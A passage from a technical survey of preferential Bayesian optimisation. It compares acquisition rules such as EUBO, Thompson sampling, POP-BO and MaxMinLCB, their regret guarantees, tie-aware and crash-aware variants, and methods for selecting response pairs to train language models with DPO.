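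The formula separates two kinds of uncertainty. H(average of p) is the total uncertainty about the answer. The average of H(p) is the aleatoric uncertainty, the noise that would remain even if the utility were known exactly, because people sometimes pick the worse option. The difference between the two terms is the epistemic uncertainty, which more answers can remove.

The four candidates from the discussion of EUBO show how much the distinction matters. The software knows the utilities of A and B well (means of 1.0 and 0.9) but is much less certain about C (0.3) and D (−2.0). With probit answers and a noise σ of 1, the six possible questions compare as follows:

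| Pair | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance that the first wins | Mutual information (bits) | Knowledge gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.14 | 54% | 0.01 | 0 |
| A and C | 1.00 | 69% | 0.25 | 0.034 |
| A and D | 1.50 | 95% | 0.13 | 0 |
| B and C | 1.00 | 66% | 0.26 | 0.022 |
| B and D | 1.50 | 95% | 0.14 | 0 |
| C and D | 1.80 | 87% | 0.29 | 0 |

The answer about A and B is the hardest to predict but would provide the least information. Its total uncertainty is 0.9955 bits, of which 0.9865 are noise, so the expected information gain is only 0.009 bits. The model already assigns high probability to the two utilities being close, so the predicted answer is close to a coin toss and observing it would barely change the model's estimates.

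González and colleagues argue against choosing the question whose answer has the highest variance, because if two candidates are equally good, that variance stays at its maximum however often the person compares them. Such a rule could keep selecting the same pair. Their pure-exploration rule instead maximises the variance of the win probability p, which falls as answers accumulate.

A and D are the opposite case. The gap between their utilities is very uncertain, but A wins under nearly every plausible utility function, so the answer is easy to predict and provides only 0.13 bits of information.

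The two measures of epistemic uncertainty can lead to different choices of pair. Mutual information is highest for C and D, whereas the variance of the win probability is highest for B and C, at 0.073 compared with 0.057 for C and D. Entropy gives more weight to changes in probabilities close to 0 or 1.

### Information about the best candidate

Comparing C with D has no immediate value, even though it has the highest mutual information. The difference between them is the most uncertain of the six, but C has only a 23% chance of being the best of the four candidates and D has 2%. A rule that seeks information about the whole utility function devotes questions to candidates that the person will never use. Brochu and colleagues objected to learning the whole function for this reason. In González and colleagues' tests, pure exploration gave reasonable results but did worse with two parameters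 than with one, because the larger range was harder to cover.

The software could instead calculate how much an answer reveals about which candidate is best. Comparing A with C would reveal about 0.15 bits, as would comparing B with C, while comparing C with D would reveal only 0.07. This measure is closer to what the user needs, but it is harder to calculate because it requires the probability that each candidate is best after each possible answer.

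Max-value entropy search, a rule designed for numerical measurements, seeks information about the function's highest value. *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Astudillo, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of it on comparisons. The paper warns that the rule assumes the software will see the utilities of the chosen candidates, so it may overrate pairs with very different utilities. Seeing D's utility would reveal a lot about D, but learning that D lost to A would not. The rule did well on some of the paper's six test problems and poorly on others.

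Eliminating weak candidates also keeps the search for information focused on the strong ones. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called MR-LPF that works in rounds. Within each round, it selects the pair whose difference is most uncertain. At the end of the round, it drops every candidate that is unlikely to be the best according to its confidence intervals. In the example, it would drop D, because the difference between D and A is −0.53 even at 1.645 standard deviations above the mean difference. The most uncertain remaining pairs would then be A with C and B with C.

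A simpler remedy is to keep the candidate with the highest posterior mean in the pair and choose the most informative challenger. A's most informative challenger is C, so this rule gives the same pair as EUBO here.

### Drawing a utility function at random

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, draws one utility function at random from the posterior and tries whichever candidate is best under that function. Each candidate's chance of being picked therefore equals the posterior probability that it is best. For the four candidates, those probabilities are 57% for A, 18% for B, 23% for C and 2% for D. A user doesn't have to set a weight for exploration, because the draws vary less as the posterior narrows.

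A comparison needs two candidates, and duelling Thompson sampling gets them from two draws. The simplest version, which Lazzaro, Buffelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Finite Time Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization*, analyse, repeats four steps:

1. Fit the surrogate to the answers so far.
2. Draw a utility function from the posterior and find its best candidate.
3. Draw another function independently and find its best candidate.
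4. Ask the person to compare the two candidates, and record the answer.

In the example, this procedure compares A with C 27% of the time, A with B 20% and B with C 8%. It almost never compares C with D, because both draws would have to favour an unlikely candidate.

In the remaining cases the two draws usually agree. The chance that both pick the same candidate is 41%, and the published procedure does not prevent this. Comparing a candidate with itself gives a 50-50 answer under every utility function, so it carries no information. This does no harm if the aim is to show the person good options at every step and the candidate is the best one, but in a tuning session with 50 questions it wastes one of them. The software can redraw the second function until the candidates differ, which raises the chance of comparing A with C to about 48%. With continuous parameters, exact matches are rare,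 but late in the search the two draws may often pick settings that the person cannot tell apart.

González and colleagues' earlier version avoids the problem by choosing the two candidates in different ways. It uses the Copeland score, which comes from the study of voting and tournaments: the share of all candidates that a given candidate would beat with a probability of at least 50%. Their "soft" version averages the win probabilities themselves. The procedure is:

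1. Draw a random function from the posterior and convert it into a win probability for every pair.
2. Calculate each candidate's soft Copeland score, its average chance of beating an opponent picked evenly from the whole range. The candidate with the highest score goes into the pair.
3. For its opponent, choose the candidate against which its win probability has the highest posterior variance.

If each draw is a utility function, maximising the soft Copeland score selects the candidate with the highest utility in that draw, because a higher utility improves the odds against every opponent. The opponent can't be the same candidate, because a candidate's chance of beating itself is exactly 50% and has no variance. For the four candidates, this version would compare A with C 57% of the time, B with C 41% and C with D 2%. Every pair includes C, the most uncertain candidate that still has a fair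 chance of being best.

González and colleagues fit their Gaussian process to pairs rather than to single candidates. A draw from such a model may have A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so no candidate is best. The score is useful because it can still rank the candidates by their average win probability. Its disadvantage is that the software must average over the whole range of opponents for every candidate.

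Lazzaro and colleagues avoid this averaging by choosing a kernel for pairs that rules out such cycles:

k( (x₁, x₁′), (x₂, x₂′) ) = k(x₁, x₂) + k(x₁′, x₂′) − k(x₁, x₂′) − k(x₁′, x₂)

This is the covariance between the utility differences u(x₁) − u(x₁′) and u(x₂) − u(x₂′). They prove that every draw from the resulting posterior is a difference between two utilities. The software can therefore score all candidates against any fixed reference candidate, and the choice of reference does not affect which one scores highest.

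González and colleagues' procedure performed best of the six methods in their own tests, which allowed 200 comparisons on functions with one or two parameters. It did much worse in *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, where each method had only 30 comparisons. It finished furthest from the optimum on four of seven functions and took about 11 times as much computing time as that paper's own method. The two papers also used different functions and software, so the smaller budget may not fully explain the worse results.

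### Optimistic and cautious bounds

The method proposed in that paper, POP-BO, explores through optimism rather than chance. It works with a set of plausible utility functions:

1. Find the function that fits the answers best, and keep every function whose log-likelihood is within a set margin of it.
2. Take the candidate that was new in the previous question as the reference.
3. For every other candidate, find the plausible function that gives it the largest advantage over the reference.
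4. Choose the candidate whose largest advantage is greatest, and ask the person to compare it with the reference.

If the optimistic estimate is right, the search has found a better candidate; otherwise, the answers tend to rule out the functions that made the candidate look good.

An upper bound of the mean plus two standard deviations illustrates how POP-BO chooses a pair, although POP-BO does not use a Gaussian posterior. With A as the reference, the largest plausible advantage over A is 0.18 for B, 1.31 for C and 0.01 for D, so the method compares C with A. C then becomes the reference, even if it lost. If the estimates have barely changed, A has the largest plausible advantage over C, at 2.71, so the method compares the same pair again.

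Using the previous candidate as the reference saves trials. The paper's example is tuning a building's temperature, where heating a room can take tens of minutes. If the occupants remember the previous setting, they need to experience only one new setting to answer each question.

Moving the reference can change which candidate an optimistic upper-bound rule chooses, but not which candidate a given Thompson draw selects. Lazzaro and colleagues demonstrate this on a one-parameter function after 200 random comparisons.

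*Bandits with Preference Feedback*, by Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause, introduces MaxMinLCB, a method that chooses both candidates together by combining caution with optimism. It calculates a lower bound on the probability that each candidate beats each possible opponent. For each candidate, it finds the opponent that gives the lowest bound. It then picks the candidate for which this lowest bound is highest and pairs it with that opponent.

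As an illustration, take the logistic win probability at the mean utilities and subtract half the standard deviation of the difference:

| Candidate | Worst match-up | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | 0.17 |
| B | C | 0.14 |
| C | A | −0.17 |
| D | C | −0.81 |

A crude bound like this can fall below zero. MaxMinLCB would choose A, then C as its strongest challenger. The bound is pessimistic about A, so A has to be a safe choice. It is also optimistic about the challenger, which favours an uncertain candidate like C over a known one like B.

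### Regret

Theorists usually judge these methods by regret, which measures how far the candidates shown to the person fall short of the best one, x\*. Pásztor and colleagues define the regret of one question as

½ ( P(x\* beats x₁) + P(x\* beats x₂) − 1 )

and add this up over all T questions. A question that pairs the best candidate with one it beats 73% of the time adds 0.115. Comparing the best candidate with itself adds nothing, and no question can add more than 0.5. If total regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per question approaches zero.

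Regret is a suitable measure when the person bears the consequences of every option tried during the search, as with a series of restaurant recommendations. It is less suitable for a designer who cares only about the final result, because it penalises a bad candidate even when seeing it was informative.

Pásztor and colleagues ran each method for 2,000 questions on seven standard functions and a set of Yelp restaurant ratings. MaxInP, a rule that picks the most uncertain pair among the candidates that could still be best, had the highest regret, or tied for it, on seven of the eight problems. But it may still have learned enough to make a good final recommendation.

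In a test where every method used the same confidence bounds, MaxMinLCB had low regret on all eight problems. MultiSBM, which selects candidates in the same way as POP-BO, came closest to it. MaxMinLCB had lower regret than MultiSBM on four problems, including the restaurant ratings and several functions with many local optima. MultiSBM had lower regret on the other four, which were mostly smoother functions.

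### What the theorems guarantee

The proofs for POP-BO assume that the range of candidates is closed and bounded, that answers follow the logistic model and that the kernel is known. They also assume a finite upper limit B on the utility's norm, which measures how large and wiggly the function is relative to the kernel. The proofs for the other three methods below rest on similar assumptions.

The regret bounds depend on the maximum information gain Γ, the most information that T comparisons could provide about the utility under the chosen kernel. For the squared-exponential kernel, Γ grows only as a power of log T. The last column applies to that kernel and omits logarithmic factors.

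| Method | Regret grows no faster than | Questions needed to halve the bound on average regret |
|---|---|---|
| POP-BO | (ΓT)^(3/4) | 16 times as many |
| MaxMinLCB | Γ√T | 4 times as many |
| MR-LPF | √(ΓT) | 4 times as many |
| Thompson sampling with two draws | Γ√T | 4 times as many |

*Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization* presents its bound as the first of its kind for preferential Bayesian optimisation. The paper also proves that, for this kernel, the gap between the best utility and the utility of the method's final reported candidate shrinks roughly like T^(−1/4). Its regret bound is worse than the usual one for numerical measurements by a factor of about T^(1/4), which the paper suggests is reasonable because a comparison carries less information than a number.

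Later work removed that factor, so it came from the earlier method or its analysis, not from the use of comparisons. Kayal and colleagues' bound has the same order as the best bounds for numerical measurements. They conclude that the number of comparisons needed to find a nearly optimal candidate is of the same order as the number of measurements needed.

The first guarantee for duelling Thompson sampling covered its eventual result but not its rate of convergence. Astudillo and colleagues proved it while working on problems with several objectives, such as making an exoskeleton both comfortable for the wearer and low in energy use. Their method, duelling scalarised Thompson sampling, draws random weights at each step, uses them to combine the objectives, and compares the best candidates from two posterior draws. With a single objective, it reduces to the two-draw procedure.

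For a finite list of candidates, they prove that the posterior probability of being best goes to 1 for the best candidate and to 0 for the others. With one objective and no ties, suppose two candidates both kept a positive probability of being best forever. Because the draws are independent, the chance of comparing the two would never fall below some fixed level, so the person would compare them infinitely often. The share of wins would then show which is better, and the other's probability of being best would fall to zero, which contradicts the assumption. The argument still holds if the rule redraws when both draws give the same candidate, since this only makes comparisons between different candidates more likely.

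With several objectives, the proof requires a small change to the method, so that one option in the pair is a fixed reference design with some fixed probability. Using the reference 5% of the time made almost no difference to performance in three of the test problems.

The expected-improvement rule for pairs lacks this kind of consistency. But the theorem gives no convergence rate, and Astudillo and colleagues noted that regret bounds for duelling Thompson sampling were still unknown.

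Lazzaro and colleagues gave one in 2026, for continuous ranges as well as finite lists. Their bound has the same order as the one Chowdhury and Gopalan proved in 2017 for ordinary Thompson sampling with numerical measurements. The proof first limits the regret of each question by the posterior uncertainty about the difference between the two options and about the difference between the best candidate and each option. It then shows that the uncertainty involving the best candidate is, on average, at most a constant times the uncertainty about the pair being compared. The sum of the compared pairs' uncertainties over all the questions can't exceed a limit set by Γ.

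### Twenty to a hundred questions

These bounds describe how regret grows over a long run, and they leave out constants that can be very large. One of these, κ, is larger when an answer reveals less because one option is much better than the other. Kayal and colleagues calculate that κ exceeds 22,028 if utilities range from −5 to 5. They write MaxMinLCB's bound with a factor of κ², which is about 485 million, even though regret over 100 questions cannot exceed 50. Their own method gradually restricts the questions to candidates that are close in utility, which removes the bound's dependence on κ.

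POP-BO's theorem is just as uninformative for short sessions. It requires a margin that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of answers. Suppose B is 1, so that the best candidate beats the worst at most 88% of the time, and we want 95% confidence. With fewer than 1,850 answers, the set of plausible functions under the paper's formula would always include a flat utility, meaning that the person has no preferences. In an illustration with 5 to 15 comparisons, the paper sets the margin to 1 instead, which gives useful intervals but not the theorem's guarantee.

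For Thompson sampling, the theorem requires the software to exaggerate the uncertainty in its draws. If B and the regularisation weight are both 1 and the failure parameter δ is 0.05, it must multiply the standard deviations by at least 19. With the four candidates, this would make D the best in more than a third of the draws instead of 2%. The search would then be close to random for a long time.

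The choice of kernel also affects these guarantees. Lazzaro and colleagues used the Matérn-5/2 kernel in their experiments, which allows rougher functions than the squared-exponential. With d parameters, Γ then grows roughly like T^(d/(5+d)). With five or more parameters, Γ√T grows at least as fast as T, so the bound no longer shows that average regret falls. POP-BO's theorem covers this kernel only when there is a single parameter. MR-LPF's bound remains useful for any number of parameters, at least in the long run. All of these results assume the kernel is known, but in a real session the software usually has to estimate the length-scale from a few dozen answers.

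Comparisons can also perform worse than measurements even when their bounds are of the same order. Lazzaro and colleagues simulated comparisons between 63 silver, gold and zinc catalysts using recorded hydrogen yields. They allowed 800 comparisons, a large number given that there were only 1,953 possible pairs. Their method ended with the lowest regret per question of the four preference-based methods, but ordinary Thompson sampling, which used noisy yield measurements, had much less regret after the same number of steps. Comparisons were the better choice only when a measurement cost several times as much as a comparison.

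For a session of 20 to 100 questions, experiments of that length are a better guide than the theorems. Pásztor and colleagues found that on one of their test functions, every method's regret at first grew almost linearly with the number of questions, so early differences between methods may have little to do with their long-run rates. In the POP-BO experiments, POP-BO had the smallest remaining gap after 30 comparisons on six of seven standard functions, though its lead on one of the six was negligible. qEUBO had the smallest gap on the seventh.

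The same paper also ran the methods on 30 random functions drawn from a Gaussian process. qEUBO's final recommendations were slightly better than POP-BO's, but its regret was more than 2.5 times as high. POP-BO would suit occupants who have to experience every temperature tried, while qEUBO would suit a designer who will keep only the final result. Part of qEUBO's advantage came from POP-BO's rule for choosing which point to report. POP-BO reported the candidate from the question with the least uncertainty, which is the choice the convergence theorem covers. When it instead reported the best point of the best-fitting function, it converged faster than qEUBO.

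## Fitting the questions to human answers and costly trials

The acquisition rules so far assume that the person can always say which option is better. They also do not account for the time trials take, although running a test vehicle or a factory machine can take longer than judging the result.

### Differences too small to notice

If two settings feel the same, a forced choice between them is close to a coin toss, yet the ordinary probit model counts it as a preference. GLISp avoids this by accepting "about the same" as an answer. Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues (2025), in *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, give that answer a probability. In their model the person perceives the utility gap plus some noise, and names a winner only if the perceived gap is larger than a threshold γ, the just-noticeable difference. With g = u(A) − u(B) and σ as the noise in the difference,

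P(A preferred) = Φ( (g − γ) / σ )

P(B preferred) = Φ( (−g − γ) / σ )

and "about the same" takes the remaining probability. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, a γ of 0.04 and the paper's default noise (σ = 0.057) give:

| Gap in A's favour | A preferred | About the same | B preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| 0.04 | 50% | 42% | 8% |
| 0.12 | 92% | 8% | 0.2% |

A tie is evidence that two utilities are close, which a single forced choice cannot provide. The software estimates γ from the answers but has to use a fixed value for σ. Setting σ four times too high or too low made no significant difference in simulations, perhaps because the estimate of γ partly compensates for the error.

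The method, CPBO, always compares one new candidate with the previous trial. It picks the candidate whose answer would reveal most about the highest utility in the range. Astudillo and colleagues had warned that an earlier rule of this kind assumed the software would see the utilities themselves. CPBO works with the three possible answers instead:

1. Draw plausible values for the highest utility from the posterior.
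2. For each value, discard the utility functions in which either option exceeds it, and recalculate the probabilities of the three answers.
3. Score the candidate by how much this reduces the uncertainty about the answer, on average.

This gives the right quantity because information is symmetric, meaning the answer reveals as much about the maximum as the maximum would reveal about the answer. A gap far below γ usually produces a tie, and a gap far above it makes the winner predictable, so CPBO favours candidates whose expected gap is near γ.

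The benefit depends on how often ties occur. These are the average gaps to the optimum on the two-parameter Branin function after 30 trials, with simulated answers:

| Ties among random pairs | EUBO | CPBO with γ fixed at 0 | CPBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| 21% | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| 43% | 0.044 | 0.046 | 0.021 |

With γ at 0.04, CPBO had the smallest average gap on all seven test functions. EUBO was better when there were no ties, and slightly better on two functions when 15% of random pairs were ties.

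The tests favoured CPBO in two ways. The simulated person followed the same model as CPBO's surrogate, and the other methods received a random winner in place of each tie, so they had less information. To isolate the effect of the acquisition rule, Erarslan and colleagues also paired the tie-aware surrogate with two rules based on upper confidence bounds. Both did worse than CPBO, but they were weak baselines, since EUBO with forced choices usually beat them too. Testing EUBO with the tie-aware surrogate would have shown more clearly how much the entropy rule adds.

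An undecided person may also say "the same" because two samples are bad in different ways and hard to weigh against each other. The likelihood treats that answer as evidence of nearly equal utility, which may be wrong.

### Reusing an earlier trial

A rule that chooses both options needs two new trials for every question. If each trial and each answer uses one unit, a budget of 30 units covers 10 such questions, or about 15 if each question reuses an earlier trial.

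Erarslan and colleagues tested EUBO on seven simulated functions in three ways: comparing two new options, comparing each new trial with the previous one, and comparing each new trial with five earlier ones. When answers and trials cost the same, reusing the previous trial gave the best final recommendation on six functions, though often by a small margin. Comparing two new options did best on all seven when only answers had a cost, as did making five comparisons per trial when only trials had a cost.

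CPBO's restriction to the previous trial comes from work with an extruder that turns plant protein into a fibrous meat substitute. A change of settings takes 5 to 10 minutes to reach the product, and the operator has to judge the product while it is warm. Three operators tuned the temperature, water feed and screw speed. Each first compared 15 prepared samples, which had been frozen and reheated, and then made 15 more. Each operator answered "the same" two to four times.

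All three were satisfied with the final setting, and none found a better setting in one to four further attempts. No other method ran on the extruder, so the study shows the procedure is practical but not that it beats the alternatives. Choosing a setting took about five minutes of computing, which suits an extruder but would be far too slow for someone comparing pictures.

If earlier results can be saved, for example as plots or recordings, the best trial so far can be the reference instead. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* compared these approaches in simulation, with the same number of trials for each. EUBO's average final performance (higher is better) was 0.85 with the best trial as the reference, and 0.83 with either the last trial as the reference or two new options. Results varied by more than 0.1 between functions, so the choice made little difference.

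### Trials that fail

A quadcopter that crashes halfway through a flip leaves little to compare. The method in the same paper, CrashPBO, lets the user report a crash, which can also mean any result they want to rule out. The software turns each report into virtual comparisons:

- A crashed setting loses to every setting that has not crashed.
- A new successful setting beats every setting that has crashed.
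- If neither option crashed, the software records the person's own answer as usual.

After 12 successes and 5 crashes, the surrogate has 60 virtual comparisons, each ranking a crashed setting below a successful one. The kernel spreads the low utility to neighbouring settings, so EUBO tends to avoid them without any change to its formula. C-GLISp instead estimates feasibility separately from utility.

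Those 60 comparisons come from only 17 trials, but the likelihood treats them as independent. The surrogate may therefore become too certain that everything near a crash is bad, which would be a problem if the best setting lay just inside the safe region. This did not reduce average performance in the simulations, where half the range counted as a crash. With the best trial as the reference, the share of trials that crashed fell from 30% to 11%, and final performance rose slightly, from 0.85 to 0.87.

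Real people used CrashPBO on three robots. Three lab members each tuned a quadcopter's backflip over 15 trials from the same starting point, with two or three crashes each. One ended with a small flip, one with a round flip and one with a fast flip. A crashed trial took a median of 75 seconds, compared with 25 for a successful one.

On a motorised pendulum that had to swing itself upright, 4 of 20 trials failed with CrashPBO, 8 with EUBO and 9 with random settings. With a small weight attached, the failure counts were 6, 8 and 12. Each count comes from a single run, so chance could explain much of the difference.

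CrashPBO does not guarantee safety, because it has to try settings that crash to learn which ones to avoid. Its first comparison must also include at least one setting that works.

### Many parameters

On the quadcopter, the crashes happened near the limits of the parameter ranges. With many parameters, almost the whole search space is near the limit of at least one range. If "near" means in the outer 5% at either end of a range, this applies to 19% of all possible settings with two parameters and 97% with 33.

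A Gaussian process tends to be most uncertain near the boundary, so acquisition rules are biased towards it, as *BOCK* (2018) explains. With one or two parameters this matters little, because a few trials at the edges remove the uncertainty. *New Heuristics for Parallel and Scalable Bayesian Optimization* (2018) notes that with many parameters, removing it takes a great many trials in places where we don't expect the optimum to be. The number of corners in the search space grows from 4 with two parameters to 8.6 billion with 33.

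But a trial at the edge is not always exploration. *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (2024) shows that such trials can also occur when the surrogate gives some parameters very long length-scales, which makes them almost irrelevant to the prediction. The rule may then push those parameters to their limits, even though the surrogate predicts nearly the same result there as at the incumbent.

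Large unexplored regions also make the acquisition function almost flat, according to *MF-SCBO* (2026), so the software struggles to find its highest point. In *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025) trace many failures to this flatness, which they attribute to how software initialises the Gaussian process. They found that methods that encourage local search work better. These papers all concern numerical measurements, but preferential methods use the same kind of surrogate.

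The trust-region method of Menn and colleagues applies local search to comparisons. Its region is a box around the incumbent that starts at 80% of each parameter's range. With d parameters, the box doubles in size after d wins in a row and halves after d losses in a row, or four if d is less than four. If it shrinks below about 1% of the range, the search restarts elsewhere. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization over High-Dimensional Search Spaces* (2021) warns that a large box can still lead to too many trials at its boundary. To avoid this, it starts from good settings and changes only a few parameters at a time.

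PrefSQP, another of Menn and colleagues' methods, compares the current setting with d close neighbours. It uses the surrogate's slope and curvature to predict the direction of the nearest peak, then chooses how far to move in that direction.

On random functions with 8 to 96 parameters, local methods did best when there were many parameters and the utility changed over short distances. On smooth functions, they sometimes got stuck near a poor starting point and did worse than the global methods. The trust-region method was the most robust because its first box covers most of the range.

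The trust-region method's clearest advantage was in the quality of its trials throughout the search. On the simulated hopping robot with 33 settings, the scores of all its trials added up to about 92,000, compared with 17,000 for GLISp and 7,000 for qEUBO. Its lead in final results is uncertain. Its best trial scored 768 on average, compared with 630 for GLISp and 629 for qEUBO, but the standard deviations were about 300 over ten runs.

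Those runs had a head start of 165 random trials. When the runs started from just two random settings, the slope-based methods' best results were worse than those of random search, and the trust-region method only matched random search on the hopping robot. Local search is therefore a good choice when an existing controller already works tolerably. All the answers were simulated, and few people would sit through the 330 further trials that the hopping robot needed.

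### Adding numerical measurements

Even a score too rough to replace the person's judgement, like those Zhu and her co-authors tried for the overtaking car, can reduce the number of questions. Theiner and colleagues model the person's utility as

utility = numerical score + correction

The software first fits a Gaussian process to the scores from simulated runs, then learns the correction from comparisons. Let m be A's predicted lead over B on the score, v the variance of that prediction, and r the difference between the two corrections. Then

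P(A preferred) = Φ( (m + r) / √(v + σ²) )

Suppose A leads by 1 on the score, σ is 1 and there is no correction yet. If the score is known exactly, A has an 84% chance of winning. If v is 3, the chance falls to 69%, so an uncertain score has less influence. If the person keeps choosing B, r becomes negative and the surrogate moves away from the score.

Their other model treats the score and the utility as two correlated functions and estimates the correlation. Its results were less consistent, and the researchers suggest this is because the correlation is hard to estimate from limited data.

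They tested both models on an automated car's route planner, tuning five weights on acceleration and jerk. The score measured how closely a simulated drive matched the speeds of a range of human drivers. A simulated passenger preferred the drive that better matched one particular driver. After 100 scored drives and no comparisons, both models recommended settings about as good as those found after 10 to 15 comparisons without any scored drives. Each comparison needs two drives, so this saved 20 to 30 drives with a passenger on board.

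The gain may be smaller with real passengers, because the score and the simulated passenger's taste both came from models of human driving. A passenger who wanted something quite different would first have to answer enough questions to outweigh the score.

### Answers that contradict each other

The likelihood allows for occasional mistakes, but it still assumes a fixed utility. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, note that people may have circular preferences or change their goal during the session. If the goal changes, the early answers describe a utility that no longer applies, yet the standard likelihood gives them the same weight as recent ones. Repeating an early question later in the session is a simple check for this.

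When every question includes the incumbent, one ordinary mistake can set the search back. If a worse setting replaces the incumbent, some later challengers will look like progress because they beat the replacement, although they are worse than the old incumbent. The person may never see the old incumbent again. In a trust-region search, the box also moves to the wrong place.

When the reference is always the previous trial, a wrong answer still distorts the surrogate, but it does not affect which setting is carried into the next question. The disadvantage is that the comparisons form a chain, which Shah and colleagues found inefficient for estimating the quality of unrelated items. A surrogate reduces this problem by linking similar settings that the person never compared directly.

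One safeguard is to repeat the question whenever the incumbent loses, and replace the incumbent only if it loses again. In the earlier example of 39 worse challengers and a 5% error rate, this raises the best setting's chance of surviving from 14% to 91% and adds only about two questions. A better challenger now has to win twice, so it replaces the incumbent 90% of the time instead of 95%. These figures assume that the repeat uses fresh trials, so that the mistakes are independent.

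People can also rank several candidates at once, and a ranking cannot contain a cycle. Ou and colleagues compared six answer formats in an online study of 360 people, who judged text summaries and image colours. They recommend showing several options together and letting people indicate how far apart the options are. That is practical for pictures and text, but an extruder operator would have to make every sample in the list and keep them all warm.

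## Choosing response pairs for training language models

When developers collect comparisons to train a language model, each prompt is a separate problem. A good answer to a tax question doesn't answer a cooking question, so no incumbent carries over from one prompt to the next. Language models have already written the candidate responses, so the software picks from a short list instead of searching a continuous range. It usually requests one comparison per prompt, and the result affects other prompts only through the neural network that scores responses to all of them.

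The comparisons are used to train a reward model or the language model itself, so nobody needs to keep the winning response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before training.

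DPO gives every response y an implicit reward,

r(y) = β ( log π(y) − log π₀(y) )

where π(y) is the probability of the response under the model in training, π₀(y) is its probability under the frozen copy, and β controls how closely the model stays to that copy. Training then minimises −log s( r(winner) − r(loser) ), where s is the logistic function. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with the language model as its own surrogate.

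In 2024, Vikranth Dwaracherla and colleagues used double Thompson sampling, which compares the winners of two random draws, to collect data for reward models. The same year, William Muldrew and colleagues proposed a rule for choosing DPO's training pairs. Later experiments gave conflicting results on whether active selection beats picking pairs at random.

### Thirty responses and one question

Melikidze and colleagues built ActiveUltraFeedback, a pipeline for comparing selection rules on the same prompts. Their main experiments used about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, in batches of 64. For each batch, the pipeline works as follows.

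1. Thirty language models, with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters, answer every prompt.
2. An ensemble of 20 reward-model heads gives every response an upper and a lower bound on its reward, one or two standard deviations either side of the mean score.
3. A selection rule picks two of the 30 responses to each prompt.
4. Another language model, Qwen 3 235B, judges the two responses, and the pipeline records which one it preferred.
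5. The heads train on the answers collected so far.

The judge scores each response separately, from 1 to 5, for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the response with the higher average wins. To avoid ties, the pipeline computes each score as the average of the five possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each. When the judge reasoned before scoring, its agreement with UltraFeedback's existing preferences fell from 76.7% to 73.5%, partly because it put so much probability on a single score that 11% of pairs tied.

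### Looking for a large gap

The pipeline's two new rules follow the delta learning hypothesis, which Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025. Under this hypothesis, the difference in quality between two responses matters more for training than how good either one is.

Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a random reward for each response, uniformly between its lower and upper bounds, and takes the response with the highest reward. It then draws again and takes the response with the lowest, redrawing if both draws select the same one. DeltaUCB deterministically picks the pair with the largest gap between one response's upper bound and the other's lower bound.

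The four candidates from the discussion of EUBO show how unusual these choices are. A and B are good and their rewards are well known, C's reward is uncertain, and D is probably bad. With bounds one standard deviation either side of the mean, DeltaUCB picks C and D, because C's reward could be as high as 1.3 and D's as low as −3.5. DRTS compares A with D about 75% of the time, C with D 15% and B with D 10%.

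EUBO ranks the pair C and D last of the six, and someone looking for the best candidate would learn almost nothing from comparing A with D.

DPO's first training steps show why such a pair could still be a good training example. The model and its frozen copy start out identical, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair pushes the model with the same weight, ½, regardless of how far apart the responses are or whether the label is right. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the true gap is 0.1, the better response wins only 52.5% of the time, so 95% of the push cancels out over many pairs with that gap. If the gap is 3, the better response wins 95% of the time and less than 10% cancels.

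Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, applied similar reasoning to the choice of prompts. They generated five responses to each prompt, used a reward model to predict the win probability for every pair, and kept the prompts for which those probabilities varied most. The variance is low for a question such as "Are you an AI assistant?", which gets nearly the same answer every time, and high for a request for help with hacking a computer, which may get both refusals and instructions.

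Training on the top half of prompts instead of a random half raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which automatically estimates how much people would like a model's answers, by 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points. In another experiment, training on the top tenth of UltraFeedback's prompts gave an unadjusted win rate of 37.0%, compared with 36.4% for the whole dataset. Guo and colleagues did not compare this with a random tenth, so the result may be due to the dataset containing more examples than DPO needs.

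They also prove that the size of a prompt's gradient, which reflects how strongly the prompt changes the model, is at most a constant times the cube root of the variance in the model's own preferences. This bound can't hold for labelled pairs at the first training step, because the model's preferences are all 50% and so have zero variance, yet labelled pairs still change the model. The selection method avoids this problem by measuring variance with a separate reward model.

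### What the large gaps achieved

Melikidze and colleagues used each rule's pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model in percentage points. The DPO column averages four benchmarks: school mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2. The reward-model column is accuracy on RewardBench 2.

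| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Average gap in the judge's score | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 0.96 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best of four random responses, with one of the other three | 4 | 0.94 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 3.32 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B with Qwen 3 0.6B | 0 | 1.63 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| Most uncertain pair | 2 | 0.51 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
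| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.27 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.18 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 2.78 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.59 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

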